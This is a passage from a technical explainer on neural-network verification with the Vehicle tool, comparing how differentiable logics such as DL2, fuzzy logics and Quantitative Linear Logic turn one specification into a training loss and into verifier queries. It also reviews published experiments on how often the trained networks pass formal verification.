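Fuzzy logics are sensitive in a different way, because they have to fit every comparison between 0 and 1. When a and b are positive and a is the larger, the rule that Affeldt and colleagues use gives "a ≤ b" the degree

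1 − (a − b) / (a + b)

For the car, "2 ≤ 1.25" is then true to degree 0.77. Adding 4 to both sides, as the compiler did to produce the car's query, gives "6 ≤ 5.25", which is true to degree 0.93. The two inequalities are equivalent to a verifier, but the second produces less than a third of the first one's loss.

The remaining choices are outside the property. A training script for the car might contain

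```
losses  = load_specification("car.vcl",
                             logic=DL2DifferentiableLogic(),
                             samplers={"r": my_sampler})
logical = losses["staysOnRoad"](steer)
total   = 0.5 * prediction + 0.5 * logical
```

The script sets the logic, the sampler and the weighting, so two engineers can compile the same `car.vcl` into the same two queries and still train on different losses.

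Engineers who write their own logic are responsible for getting its rules right. The example in Vehicle's manual follows DL2 for "and", "or" and "≤", and uses 0 for "true" and 1,000,000 for "false", because Vehicle doesn't yet support infinite values. Its rule for x = y is −|x − y|. Lower numbers are better in this logic, so training a network on an equality would push the two values apart. The verifier's query would still require them to be equal, because the compiler wouldn't use this rule there.

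## What it means for the loss and the query to agree

Vehicle compiles the car's property into a loss and two queries, and its developers want all three to express the same requirement. "The same" could mean any of four things, some much stronger than others.

| Claim | What it means for the car | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Common source | The compiler generated the loss and the queries from one property, `staysOnRoad`. | True by construction |
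| Exact agreement | At any pair of readings, the loss has its ideal value exactly when the controller's output is within the limits. | Proved for some differentiable logics, false for others |
| Graded agreement | A controller with a lower loss is closer to meeting the limits. | True for a single comparison; for longer formulas it depends on the logic and on the meaning of "closer" |
| Samples suffice | If the loss is low at the readings that training tried, the verifier will find no violation. | False |

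Compiling the loss and the query from one specification guarantees little by itself, since a faulty compiler could turn every property into a loss of 0. The other three claims concern adequacy, the degree to which a low loss corresponds to the specification being met. Capucci and colleagues split adequacy into two requirements: a low loss should guarantee that the network meets the specification, and a network that meets it should have a low loss.

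### Zero loss in DL2

Fischer and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper that a DL2 formula is true if and only if its loss is 0. This follows from the rules in the last section, since the loss for a comparison is 0 exactly when the comparison holds, and the rules for "and" and "or" preserve this agreement.

For the car, write ℓ(r) for the DL2 loss at a pair of readings r. The theorem then ties the loss to the queries:

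neither query has a solution if and only if ℓ(r) = 0 for every plausible r

Capucci and colleagues object that a theorem about a loss of 0 is of little use because the loss is never exactly 0 in practice. This is too strong for a single pair of readings but fair for a whole training run. DL2's loss is exactly 0 whenever the comparisons hold, and the one-weight controller in the last section reached 0 for the readings 2 and 1 in nine steps. But when the data conflict with the requirement, as the careless driver's record did, training can settle on a compromise with a positive loss. The theorem then establishes only that the formula is false, whether the loss is 0.001 or 1,000.

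They also object that the theorem doesn't explain why reducing the loss should bring a network closer to satisfying the formula. With DL2, a lower loss doesn't always mean the network is closer. In the ACAS Xu example, at least one of four comparisons had to hold. They failed by 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, so the loss, which is the product of these numbers, was 0.056. A second network that fails all four by 0.3 has a loss of 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, about a seventh as large, but it has to change a score difference by 0.3 to satisfy the requirement, while the first network needs a change of only 0.2.

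The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. If ten alternatives each fail by 0.00001, the product is 10⁻⁵⁰, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer rounds it to 0, which is supposed to mean "true".

### Three properties that no "and" can combine

A designer who wants better graded agreement has to choose the rule for "and" carefully. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied this choice for robots that learn tasks written in signal temporal logic, or STL. In their convention, higher values mean "more true". If A is the function that combines the values of several conditions, the three properties in their no-go result, which the last section described informally, are:

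- **Idempotence:** combining a value with itself changes nothing, so A(v, v, …, v) = v.
- **Associativity:** grouping doesn't matter, so A(a, A(b, c)) = A(A(a, b), c) = A(a, b, c).
- **Shadow-lifting:** when all the conditions have the same value, other than 0, a small improvement in any one of them improves the result. In symbols, ∂A/∂vᵢ > 0 for every i.

The name "shadow-lifting" refers to a defect of the minimum, which depends only on the worst condition and so leaves the others in its shadow.

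The lists 1, 1, 1 + ε and 1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε, for a small positive ε, show why no function A has all three properties. Associativity lets us group the two equal values in each list, and idempotence reduces each pair to a single value, so both lists give A(1, 1 + ε). But the second list has one more improved condition, so by shadow-lifting its result should be higher.

Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity, so brackets that don't change a verifier's result can still affect training. When A, B and C have equal values, the slope of "A and B and C" with respect to each condition is 1/3. For "A and (B and C)", the slope is 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

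They also prove that no "and" function A can be smooth, idempotent and sound, a result that bears more directly on the query. Here "sound" means that the sign of A always shows whether the formula is true. Suppose one condition has value 0 and the other has a positive value b. Raising the first value slightly makes the formula true and lowering it makes the formula false, so A changes sign there, and A(0, b) must be 0 for every positive b. By the same argument, A(b, 0) = 0. Since A is smooth, its slope at (0, 0) is therefore 0 in both directions, which makes A(ε, ε) negligible compared with ε as ε approaches 0. This contradicts idempotence, which requires A(ε, ε) = ε.

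It follows from the first half of this argument that designers must choose between a sign that is always right and a guarantee that improving any condition has an effect. If the sign is always right, there are points where improving b has no effect.

### Machine-checked results on six logics

Researchers had defined soundness differently for different logics, or not at all. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) gave one definition for all of them and checked six logics in the Coq theorem prover (now Rocq). Under this definition, a logic is sound if every formula that receives the logic's value for "true" is true, and every formula that receives its value for "false" is false. It places no condition on the values in between.

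| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yager | No | Yes | No | No |
| Product | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DL2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, without "not" |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, without "not" |

As the no-go result requires, no logic has "yes" in all of the first three columns.

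The failures in the last column matter because training could reach a loss of exactly 0 at a point where a verifier would report a violation. In the formula "3 ≤ 2 or 6 ≤ 4", both comparisons are false, but under the rule for comparisons in the last section each is true to degree 0.8. Łukasiewicz's "or" adds the two degrees and caps the sum at 1, so the formula counts as completely true and the loss is 0. Yager's logic with r = 2 gives the same result, because √(0.8² + 0.8²) is about 1.13, which is also capped at 1. The 2025 Vehicle paper listed both logics among its five options.

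Affeldt and colleagues report that the work in Rocq exposed errors in the literature, which they corrected. The most prominent gaps were that nobody had established the soundness of Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic and that parts of the proofs of shadow-lifting were missing. In the 2026 extended version, Affeldt and colleagues added formal proof rules for DL2 and for a restricted form of Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic, and proved those rules sound.

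The 2024 formalisation left out quantifiers to keep the language simple. Its soundness results therefore apply to a formula such as "−1.25 < s < 1.25" at one pair of readings, but not to the same formula with "for all" in front of it.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) keeps a slope for every condition, but the sign is sometimes wrong. It builds on linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In linear logic, an assumption is a resource that a proof can't freely copy or discard. This suits losses, because counting a loss twice is different from counting it once.

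The values run from −∞, "completely true", to +∞, "completely false", and a value of 0 or below counts as true. The comparison "a ≤ b" becomes a − b, with no cut-off at 0. With natural logarithms, the rules for combining two values are

a and b: (1/p) log(e^{pa} + e^{pb})

a or b: −(1/p) log(e^{−pa} + e^{−pb})

The number p is the hardness. As it grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two values and "or" approaches the smaller. One equation in Capucci and colleagues' paper swaps these two formulas, although the paper's Vehicle code has the correct "and". Anyone who implemented the logic from that equation would train on "or" where the specification has "and".

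The slope of "and" with respect to a is e^{pa} / (e^{pa} + e^{pb}), which is never 0 and is larger for the worse condition. With values of 0.5 and −0.5, the slopes are 0.73 and 0.27 at p = 1, and 0.993 and 0.007 at p = 5. The operation is associative and nearly idempotent, because "A and A" exceeds A by (log 2)/p.

That small excess can change the sign of the result. Suppose two conditions both have the value −0.1, so both are true. At p = 1 their conjunction is −0.1 + 0.69, or about +0.59, so the true formula looks false. At p = 20 it is about −0.07, which has the right sign.

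The soft "or" errs in the opposite direction. Two conditions at +0.1 are both false, but at p = 1 their disjunction is about −0.59, which looks true. The ACAS Xu requirement with its four failed comparisons is −0.86 at p = 1, which looks safely true, and +0.14 at p = 5, which is correctly false.

For n conditions, the soft "and" is never below the largest value and exceeds it by at most (log n)/p. So if a formula contains only comparisons joined by "and", a value of 0 or less proves that the formula is true at that input. The car's property is such a formula, and at p = 1 its loss turns positive when s passes about 1.16, as if the engineer had written a slightly tighter limit than 1.25. This guarantee doesn't extend to formulas with "or". A value proves a disjunction of n comparisons true only if it is at or below −(log n)/p.

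Flinkow and colleagues prove soundness for p = ∞, where "and" is exactly the maximum and "or" exactly the minimum. In that case, a formula is true if and only if its value is at most 0. Unlike in DL2's theorem, "true" covers a range of values, so training does not have to hit one exact number. But they used p = 5 in their main experiments, and at any finite p the theorem holds only to within the margin of (log n)/p.

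The theorem's definition of truth also differs slightly from a verifier's. If a formula has the value 0, the formula and its negation both count as true, so the logic can't distinguish "<" from "≤". When s is exactly 1.25, the car's property has the value 0 at p = ∞ and counts as true, but the verifier reports a violation because the property requires s to be below 1.25. DL2 avoids this mismatch by adding its constant c when s equals 1.25.

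### The adequacy theorem

Capucci and colleagues use the same logic to give every value of the loss a meaning. Each proof in QLL has a numerical validity calculated from the values of its starting assumptions, whereas a proof in ordinary logic is either valid or not. A formula's provability is the highest validity among its proofs. For a given network, input and label, the starting assumptions come from the label and the network's outputs. For example, an output y gives an assumption with the value e^{−y}.

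They define the degree to which the network satisfies a formula at that input as e^{−loss}. Their adequacy theorem then states that, for every p,

e^{−loss of φ} = provability of φ

A loss of 0 corresponds to a provability of 1, a loss of 0.59 to about 0.55, and a loss of −0.1 to about 1.11. Provability is not a probability, since it can exceed 1.

With this theorem, each reduction in the loss increases provability, which is a form of graded agreement. Part of this is true by definition, because the degree of satisfaction is computed from the loss. The substantive part is that the theorem links this degree to a system of proof rules that behaves as a logic should. Capucci and colleagues prove that the system is consistent and that removing intermediate lemmas from a proof never lowers its validity. Bailitis and colleagues have since formalised the logic in Rocq.

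A verifier, however, must answer yes or no, and the paper has two ways of converting provability into such an answer. If every provability above 0 counts as true, every finite loss passes, even that of a controller that steers off the road. If the threshold is 1, the loss must be at most 0, which is close to the verifier's criterion, but this reading preserves "and" and "or" exactly only at p = ∞.

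The theorem is also restricted to propositional specifications, which have no genuine quantifiers. The theory can handle a "for all" over a finite list, such as the ten labels of a digit classifier, because it is just a long "and". The "for all" over every permitted change to an image's pixels ranges over infinitely many cases, so the theory does not cover it. Training uses a search for the worst point instead. Capucci and colleagues plan to add soft quantifiers based on integration, and they describe this result as a first step towards explaining why training on the loss should help a network pass verification.

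Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove a bound that would let an engineer infer from a trained network's loss that the formula holds. They point out that such a bound would be very useful, because evaluating a loss takes much less computation than running a verifier.

### Violations between the sampled points

No choice of logic can make a low loss at sampled points sufficient. Take a network with one input and three hidden neurons:

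f(x) = max(0, 100x − 54) − 2 max(0, 100x − 55) + max(0, 100x − 56)

Suppose a network f outputs 0 everywhere except between x = 0.54 and x = 0.56, where its output rises to 1 and falls back to 0. The property requires f(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1, but training tests only the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The output is 0 at all of them, so the DL2 loss is 0 and the QLL value is −0.5, and the property appears to hold by a wide margin. But f(0.55) = 1, and a verifier that searches for an x between 0 and 1 with f(x) > 0.5 will find a counterexample near x = 0.55.

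A gradient search from the eleven points would not help, because the network's output is flat at each of them and the slope is therefore 0 in any logic. That includes logics with values below 0, which usually give the search a direction even where the property holds. If the search started from ten random points instead, all ten would miss the spike about 82 per cent of the time.

An engineer could use a bound on how quickly the output changes to extend the result from the samples to every point. If f changes by at most K per unit of x and the samples are h apart, every point is within h/2 of a sample. The property then holds everywhere if the output is at least K × h/2 below its limit at each sample. In the example, K is 100 and h is 0.1, so the output would have to be 5 below the limit, but it is only 0.5 below. Closer samples reduce the required margin, but the number of samples grows exponentially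 with the number of inputs. For an image of 784 pixels, even two values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, or about 10²³⁶. Verifiers avoid checking each combination by analyzing whole ranges of inputs.

### How much of the compiler is proved correct

The theorems about DL2 and QLL concern the rules as written, so whether the files that Vehicle generates agree also depends on its compiler. Two papers by Vehicle's developers seem to conflict about how much of the compiler they have proved correct. In the 2025 Vehicle paper, Daggitt and colleagues report Agda proofs that the translations into a loss and into queries are both sound, and that the two outputs are equivalent. In the 2026 version of the paper on query compilation, Daggitt and colleagues leave a full formal proof to future work.

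For the Agda proofs, the developers formally defined Vehicle's core language and the languages that the compiler targets for training and verification. The 2025 paper doesn't specify which features of the core language the proofs cover. The car's property contains a "for all" over real numbers and a call to a network, so the machine-checked equivalence covers the whole property only if the proofs handle both.

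The 2026 paper doesn't prove the correctness of the algorithm that compiles specifications into VNN-LIB queries, including the algebra that eliminates the readings in metres. The algorithm accepts a language with tensors, several networks and quantifiers over real numbers, as long as "for all" and "exists" are not nested inside each other. Daggitt and colleagues argue informally that nearly every step rewrites one part of a formula without affecting the rest, so each can be checked separately. The exception is the step that records what each network input must equal and moves that equation to another part of the formula. They consider this step safe because each equation constrains only a variable that the compiler has just created. The arithmetic is correct if the separate equation solver is correct. This argument applies only to the queries, since the paper doesn't deal with the loss.

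Both works describe the translation mathematically, but the compiler is a Haskell program. A bug in the compiler could make the loss and the query differ without invalidating the Agda proofs.

An engineer can use DL2's theorem to check for such errors quickly, because the loss must be positive, apart from rounding, at every counterexample the verifier returns. For example, the counterexample for the controller that always returns 0 has two readings of 3.2 metres. There s = 3.2, so the loss should be 3.2 − 1.25 = 1.95. If the generated loss function returned 0 for those readings, the loss and the query would not express the same requirement. The test works best on an untrained network, which usually has many counterexamples.

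## Do networks trained on the loss pass the query?

Training on a logical loss often helps a network pass verification, but in most published experiments the trained networks still fail for many inputs. Researchers measure success with two percentages. Attack-tested satisfaction is the share of test cases in which a gradient search finds no violation, and verified satisfaction is the share in which a verifier proves that none exists. On the same cases, verified satisfaction can't exceed attack-tested satisfaction, because an attack can't find a violation that a proof has ruled out. The gap consists of cases in which the attack missed a violation or the verifier couldn't decide.

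### Training for one property and checking another

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) compared four definitions of robustness by training networks for one and verifying them against others. Each definition covers every image x within ε of a known image x̂.

| Definition | Requirement on the output f(x) |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct label has the highest score |
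| Strong classification robustness | The correct label's score is above a limit η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, since x is always within ε of x̂. The reverse doesn't hold, because standard robustness allows the output to change by as much as δ however close x is to x̂.

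The networks classified clothing (the Fashion-MNIST dataset) or traffic signs, and had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons so that Marabou could verify them. Casadio and colleagues trained them with DL2 losses for three of the definitions, but had no loss for classification robustness because selecting the highest-scoring label is not differentiable. The table gives verified satisfaction as a percentage, with the clothing networks before the slash and the traffic-sign networks after it.

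| Property verified | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification robustness | Trained for standard robustness | Trained for Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| Standard robustness | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

Networks trained for standard robustness passed the standard robustness query less often than networks trained for Lipschitz robustness did. The settings help explain this, since Lipschitz training aimed at a limit ten times tighter than the one Marabou checked. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness allows the output to change by at most 1, while the query allowed a change of up to 10 (δ = 10).

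Marabou also checked Lipschitz robustness, but no network passed that query for any image, not even the networks trained for it. Casadio and colleagues conclude that checking Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou, so the verifier's limits may partly explain this failure.

Strong classification robustness should imply classification robustness. If the scores are probabilities and the correct label has more than 0.5, no other label can score higher, and Casadio and colleagues set the threshold η to 0.52. But Marabou couldn't handle the layer that turns scores into probabilities, so they replaced it with one that limits each score to between −100 and 100. On that scale, the correct label can score 0.52 while another label scores higher. This may be why training for the supposedly stronger property barely improved the weaker one.

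### High scores under attack, few proofs

Early comparisons of differentiable logics had trouble separating the effect of the logic from the effect of the settings. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, a research preview from 2023, warns that a badly chosen λ, the weight of the logical loss, can make a logic with poor gradients beat the logics that should do best. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) repeated the comparison with a fairer set-up in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*. In *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, Flinkow and Monahan (2026) report that every logic in that comparison improved constraint satisfaction in tests, but none gave strong formal guarantees.

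In the poster *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025) trained digit classifiers for standard robustness with ε = 0.4, then tried to verify them on 500 test images at that radius and at two smaller ones.

| Training | Attack-tested | Verified, ε = 0.2 | Verified, ε = 0.3 | Verified, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.68% | 3 of 444 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
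| DL2 | 100% | 384 of 413 | 183 of 331 | 73 of 356 |
| Fuzzy logic | 100% | 368 of 397 | 157 of 301 | 27 of 293 |

At ε = 0.4, the poster reports verified satisfaction of 20.51 per cent for DL2 and 9.22 per cent for the fuzzy logic. Each percentage excludes more than a hundred images, presumably because the verifier didn't decide them. As shares of all 500 images, the figures are 14.6 and 5.4 per cent.

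Results also depend heavily on the radius ε, so a verified percentage means little unless ε is given. In Vehicle's tutorial, a Fashion-MNIST classifier passed verification for 413 of 500 images at the smallest radius tested, then for 149, 19 and 0 as the radius grew.

The drone results reported earlier were tested only with attacks, so they may be too optimistic in the same way. Training with a logical loss also made the drone controller less accurate. Its outputs span a range of 0.012, and without a logical loss its typical error was about 3 per cent of that range. When Flinkow and colleagues trained it for four properties, the error rose to between 5.5 and 18 per cent, depending on the property and the logic.

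### The design of the 2026 experiments

In May 2026, Flinkow and colleagues published a more detailed test of Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) against DL2, four fuzzy logics, and Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic. They used MNIST's handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST, and their own 340 photographs of dice, of which they kept 68 for testing. Each property covers all images within ε of a test image.

| Property | Requirement | ε |
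|---|---|---|
| Strong classification robustness | The correct label scores at least 0.7 (digits) or 0.6 (clothing) | 0.1 (digits) or 0.2 (clothing) |
| Classification robustness | The correct label has the highest score | 0.2 |
| Clothing/footwear | The correct label scores at least as high as every label in the opposite group | 0.1 |
| Not-both | The network never predicts two opposite faces of a die | 4/255 |
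| Exactly-one | The network predicts exactly one face from each opposite pair | 4/255 |

The networks were kept small so that verification would finish. Each had two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by two ordinary layers. Each configuration was trained five times with different random seeds. An algorithm adjusted λ during training to keep the logical loss's gradient half the size of the prediction loss's gradient.

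They then attacked the test images and used Vehicle to pass a fixed random selection of them to Marabou, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. Queries that timed out counted as undecided. Training took almost four days of computing and verification almost nine.

### Classification robustness on digits

The table gives percentages averaged over the five runs, with the standard deviation between runs for the two verified figures above zero.

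| Training | Correct labels on unaltered images | Attack using the training logic | Attack using QLL | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 97.5 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
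| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 |

With Gödel logic, the attack found no violation for 94.7 per cent of images, but Marabou proved the property for none. Marabou found a counterexample for almost every image and left only 0.4 per cent undecided, so a slow verifier doesn't explain the gap.

The attack missed these counterexamples because it used the same loss as training. In the fuzzy logics, a comparison that holds has the value 1 and a slope of 0, so a search that starts where the label is correct has no slope to follow. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same networks with a QLL loss, the Gödel figure fell from 94.7 to 0.3 per cent. Training had used the weaker search, so it seldom found violations to correct, and the Gödel networks were almost as fragile as those trained without a logical loss.

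Random testing would not have revealed the problem either. The Gödel networks correctly labelled 95.3 per cent of randomly altered images, although nearly every image had some alteration that changed the label the network gave it.

For the QLL networks, each attack failed to find a counterexample for about 68 per cent of images. Marabou proved the property for 46 per cent of the images it was run on, found counterexamples for 24 per cent and left 30 per cent undecided. If those images are typical of the test set, the property holds for between 46 and 68 per cent of images. For the DL2 networks, the same reasoning gives a range of 10 to 23 per cent.

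Results vary widely between the runs behind these averages. One good run probably accounts for nearly all of DL2's 10.4 per cent, since five results of 49, 3, 0, 0 and 0 per cent would give its mean and standard deviation. With QLL's standard deviation of 23.2, one network might pass for a quarter of the images and another for two-thirds. An engineer who trains a single network can't tell from the average which of these to expect.

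QLL was much more reliable at half the training radius. Marabou verified its networks for 88.2 per cent of images at ε = 0.1, with a standard deviation of only 2.7. This suggests that an engineer who needs robustness at 0.1 could train at 0.2, as with the tighter steering limit suggested earlier for the car. Flinkow and colleagues didn't train networks at 0.1 for this property, so their results don't show how much the larger radius helps.

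On clothing images, classification robustness was harder to verify. The verifier proved it for 23.2 per cent of images when the network was trained with QLL, and for none when it was trained with DL2 or Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic.

### A property with one comparison

Strong classification robustness helps explain why the logics differ. This property is a single comparison, so the logics' rules for "and" and "or" don't affect the loss. QLL translates the comparison the same way as Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic, while DL2 cuts the loss off at 0 once the comparison holds. Marabou verified 24.2 per cent of digit images for DL2 and 93.4 per cent for the other two logics. For clothing images, the figures were 15.2 and 99.0 per cent.

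The cut-off probably explains DL2's lower figures. Training with DL2, as with the car's loss, leaves no safety margin, and the search stalls wherever the property already holds.

The high percentages are weaker evidence that the networks are robust. The property uses raw output scores, not probabilities, so a network can satisfy it by adding the same large constant to all ten scores. This would change neither the predicted label nor the standard classification loss. The loss and the query would agree and the network would pass, but a small change to an image could still change its predicted label.

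### Two figures for clothing and footwear

In the introduction to their 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues report that QLL networks passed the clothing/footwear query for 97.4 per cent of test images. Their main table gives 87.2 per cent. The full results in the appendix include both numbers, for different values of p, the hardness of QLL's "and" and "or".

| Training | Verified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.0% ± 0.0 |
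| DL2 | 31.0% ± 19.0 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, best of four settings | 28.4% ± 16.0 |
| QLL, p = 1 (introduction) | 97.4% ± 2.5 |
| QLL, p = 2 | 90.4% ± 12.6 |
| QLL, p = 5 (main table) | 87.2% ± 12.3 |
| QLL, p = 10 | 88.0% ± 11.4 |

The introduction reports the result from the best of the four settings, while the main table uses p = 5 throughout. Choosing the best setting after seeing the test results favours QLL over DL2, which has no such setting to vary, but it doesn't affect the ranking, since even QLL's lowest figure is almost three times DL2's. Two standard deviations in the introduction, 2.7 for QLL and 16.9 for Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic, differ slightly from those in the appendix.

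The 19.0 per cent for ordinary training is odd because five separately trained networks gave exactly the same result. This is probably because the property covers only eight of the dataset's ten labels, in a clothing group (tops, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts) and a footwear group (sandals, sneakers and ankle boots). Trousers and bags belong to neither group, so any network satisfies the property for images of them, and these would make up about a fifth of a random selection. If this explanation is right, the networks with ordinary training passed for none of the images that the property restricts, and every other percentage in the table includes the same automatic passes.

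Attack-tested satisfaction was 99.8 per cent for DL2 and 99.0 per cent for QLL at p = 5. Based on these figures alone, an engineer would have preferred DL2.

### Dice

Opposite faces of a die can't both be visible in a photograph. When three faces are visible, they include exactly one from each opposite pair. The two dice properties express these facts. The table shows verified satisfaction, with p = 5 for QLL and the matching setting for Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic.

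| Training | Not-both | Exactly-one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.4% ± 12.1 | 6.2% ± 6.2 |
| DL2 | 13.5% ± 16.2 | 3.2% ± 3.0 |
| Gödel | 12.4% ± 12.1 | 2.9% ± 4.2 |
| Łukasiewicz | 12.4% ± 12.1 | 5.9% ± 6.2 |
| Product | 12.9% ± 13.2 | 3.4% ± 3.4 |
| Yager | 11.8% ± 11.3 | 3.4% ± 3.1 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 73.5% ± 19.0 | 10.6% ± 9.1 |
| QLL | 69.7% ± 17.4 | 14.7% ± 10.3 |

On not-both, Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic was slightly ahead of QLL at this setting, and the best results of the two logics were 82.4 and 82.9 per cent. They tied on strong classification robustness, where their losses are identical. Flinkow and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that QLL consistently did better than any other logic in their experiments.

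On exactly-one, QLL averaged 14.7 per cent, or ten of the 68 test photographs, and the runner-up averaged about seven. Results varied between runs by more than this difference. DL2 and all four fuzzy logics did worse than ordinary training.

For not-both, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the ordinary ones in accuracy and verified satisfaction to every printed digit. Unless the table contains a copying error, the logical loss had almost no effect on these networks.

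Two months earlier, Flinkow and Monahan had presented better results for the same kind of property, using a new logic built on similar ideas. They reported a verification rate of 100 per cent, against 51.5 per cent for DL2, while accuracy fell from 85.8 per cent with ordinary training to 78.9 per cent. They did not report how much the results varied between runs, and the later averages over five seeds were much lower for both DL2 and QLL.

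### How far the results extend

Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative because the networks, datasets and properties are simpler than those in real applications. The experiments can't separate the effect of letting the loss fall below 0 from that of QLL's smooth "and" and "or", except in the property with one comparison. The researchers also used the same weighting rule for all the logics, without tuning any of them individually. Given the 2023 warning about λ, a different rule might change the ranking of the weaker logics, but it probably wouldn't close a gap as large as the one on clothing and footwear.

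Certified training is an alternative that makes the network satisfy bounds like those a verifier computes. It gives stronger guarantees, but for fewer kinds of property.

### One formula, probably written twice

Flinkow and colleagues state that they trained and verified with the same formula. They trained in their own PyTorch framework and used Vehicle only to verify with Marabou, so sharing a formula doesn't mean that one file produced both the loss and the query.

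In the framework, an engineer writes each property as a Python class. Flinkow and colleagues give an example in their 2025 paper, a Lipschitz constraint that calculates two distances and compares them with the function `LEQ`. Vehicle can't read such a class, only properties written in its own language. The framework's PyPI page, *property-driven-ml*, lists Python and PyTorch as requirements but not Vehicle. According to the 2025 paper, Vehicle's method for generating losses was also not final at the time. This suggests that a person had to keep two versions of each property consistent, one for training and one for verification.

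Flinkow and colleagues didn't use the same formula for every logic either. Neither DL2 nor Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic has an "if … then", so both needed a simplified version. In Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic, the researchers also had to avoid comparing the correct label with itself, because that comparison always has the value 0, which interferes with the logic's rule for "and".

The appendix to the 2026 paper contains the kind of mistake that is easy to make when writing versions by hand. Strong classification robustness requires the correct label's score, y, to be at least δ. The printed QLL formula is y − δ, and QLL counts a value of 0 or below as true, so the formula requires the score to be at most δ. The code evidently has the inequality the right way round, since a loss with it reversed would not have produced networks that passed the query for 93 per cent of images.

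The 2026 results are therefore evidence about using the same formula in the loss and the query, but not about compiling both from one specification. They are still relevant to generated losses, because if Vehicle compiled the same formula with the same logic and search, the loss would have the same value at every training step, and the networks should pass the query equally often.

### A network trained on Vehicle's own loss

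One published case study does take both outputs from a single Vehicle specification. Daggitt and colleagues built a controller for a medical device that gives a patient repeated doses of a drug. It must never let the concentration of the drug in the body exceed a safe limit. With C for the concentration just before a dose, the condition on the network is

if 0 ≤ C ≤ safe limit, then C + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ safe limit

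This is enough to prevent an overdose at any later time, because the drug from earlier doses only declines after the new dose. The total therefore can't exceed the old concentration plus the new dose's peak. Daggitt and colleagues proved this step in about 1,200 lines of Rocq.

In the case study, a network with five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons was trained on the loss that Vehicle generated. Marabou, run through Vehicle, then proved that the network satisfied the specification. This shows that one specification file can be used both to train a network and to verify it.

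Daggitt and colleagues trained the drug-dosing network to demonstrate that some network could satisfy the specification. They report one success, which doesn't show how often training with the generated loss works, and they don't compare it with a network trained without that loss. A controller that never gave any drug would be useless but would still meet the overdose condition. The controller for the car in the cross-wind provides no further evidence, because Daggitt and colleagues didn't train it with Vehicle's loss.

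No published study appears to compare generated pairs of loss and query with hand-written pairs. Such a study would have to ask engineers to write a loss and a query for each of a range of properties, count how often the two disagreed, and find out how many of the disagreements the engineers noticed. Comparing how often the networks pass verification would not be enough, since a correct hand-written loss can be identical to a generated one.

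## From a verified network file to a running system

When Marabou finds no solution to either of the car's queries, it has proved a property of one file of weights. The safety requirement is about a moving car, so the engineer still has to combine this result with the model of the wind and the road in a theorem prover. The combined proof applies to a real car only if the software on board computes the function that Marabou analysed.

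### The export to Agda

After verification, the command `vehicle export` writes the specification as an Agda module. For the car, the central part looks like this, shortened and with the names used earlier:

```
postulate steer : Readings → Change

abstract
  staysOnRoad : ∀ r → Plausible r → Corrected r
  staysOnRoad = checkSpecification record
    { verificationFolder = "steer-result" }
```

The example comes from Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*. `postulate` introduces the network as an assumption, a function with a name and a type but no definition. Agda can't run or inspect the network, so a network with 20,000 nodes is no harder for Agda to handle than one with ten.

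In Agda, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. `Plausible r` is the type of proofs that the readings `r` lie within 3.25 metres of the centre line. `staysOnRoad` is a function that turns any such proof into a proof that the network's output is an adequate correction. An Agda user normally has to write such a function by hand, but the macro `checkSpecification` runs Vehicle while Agda checks the file, and supplies the proof if Vehicle confirms that the verification result is still valid.

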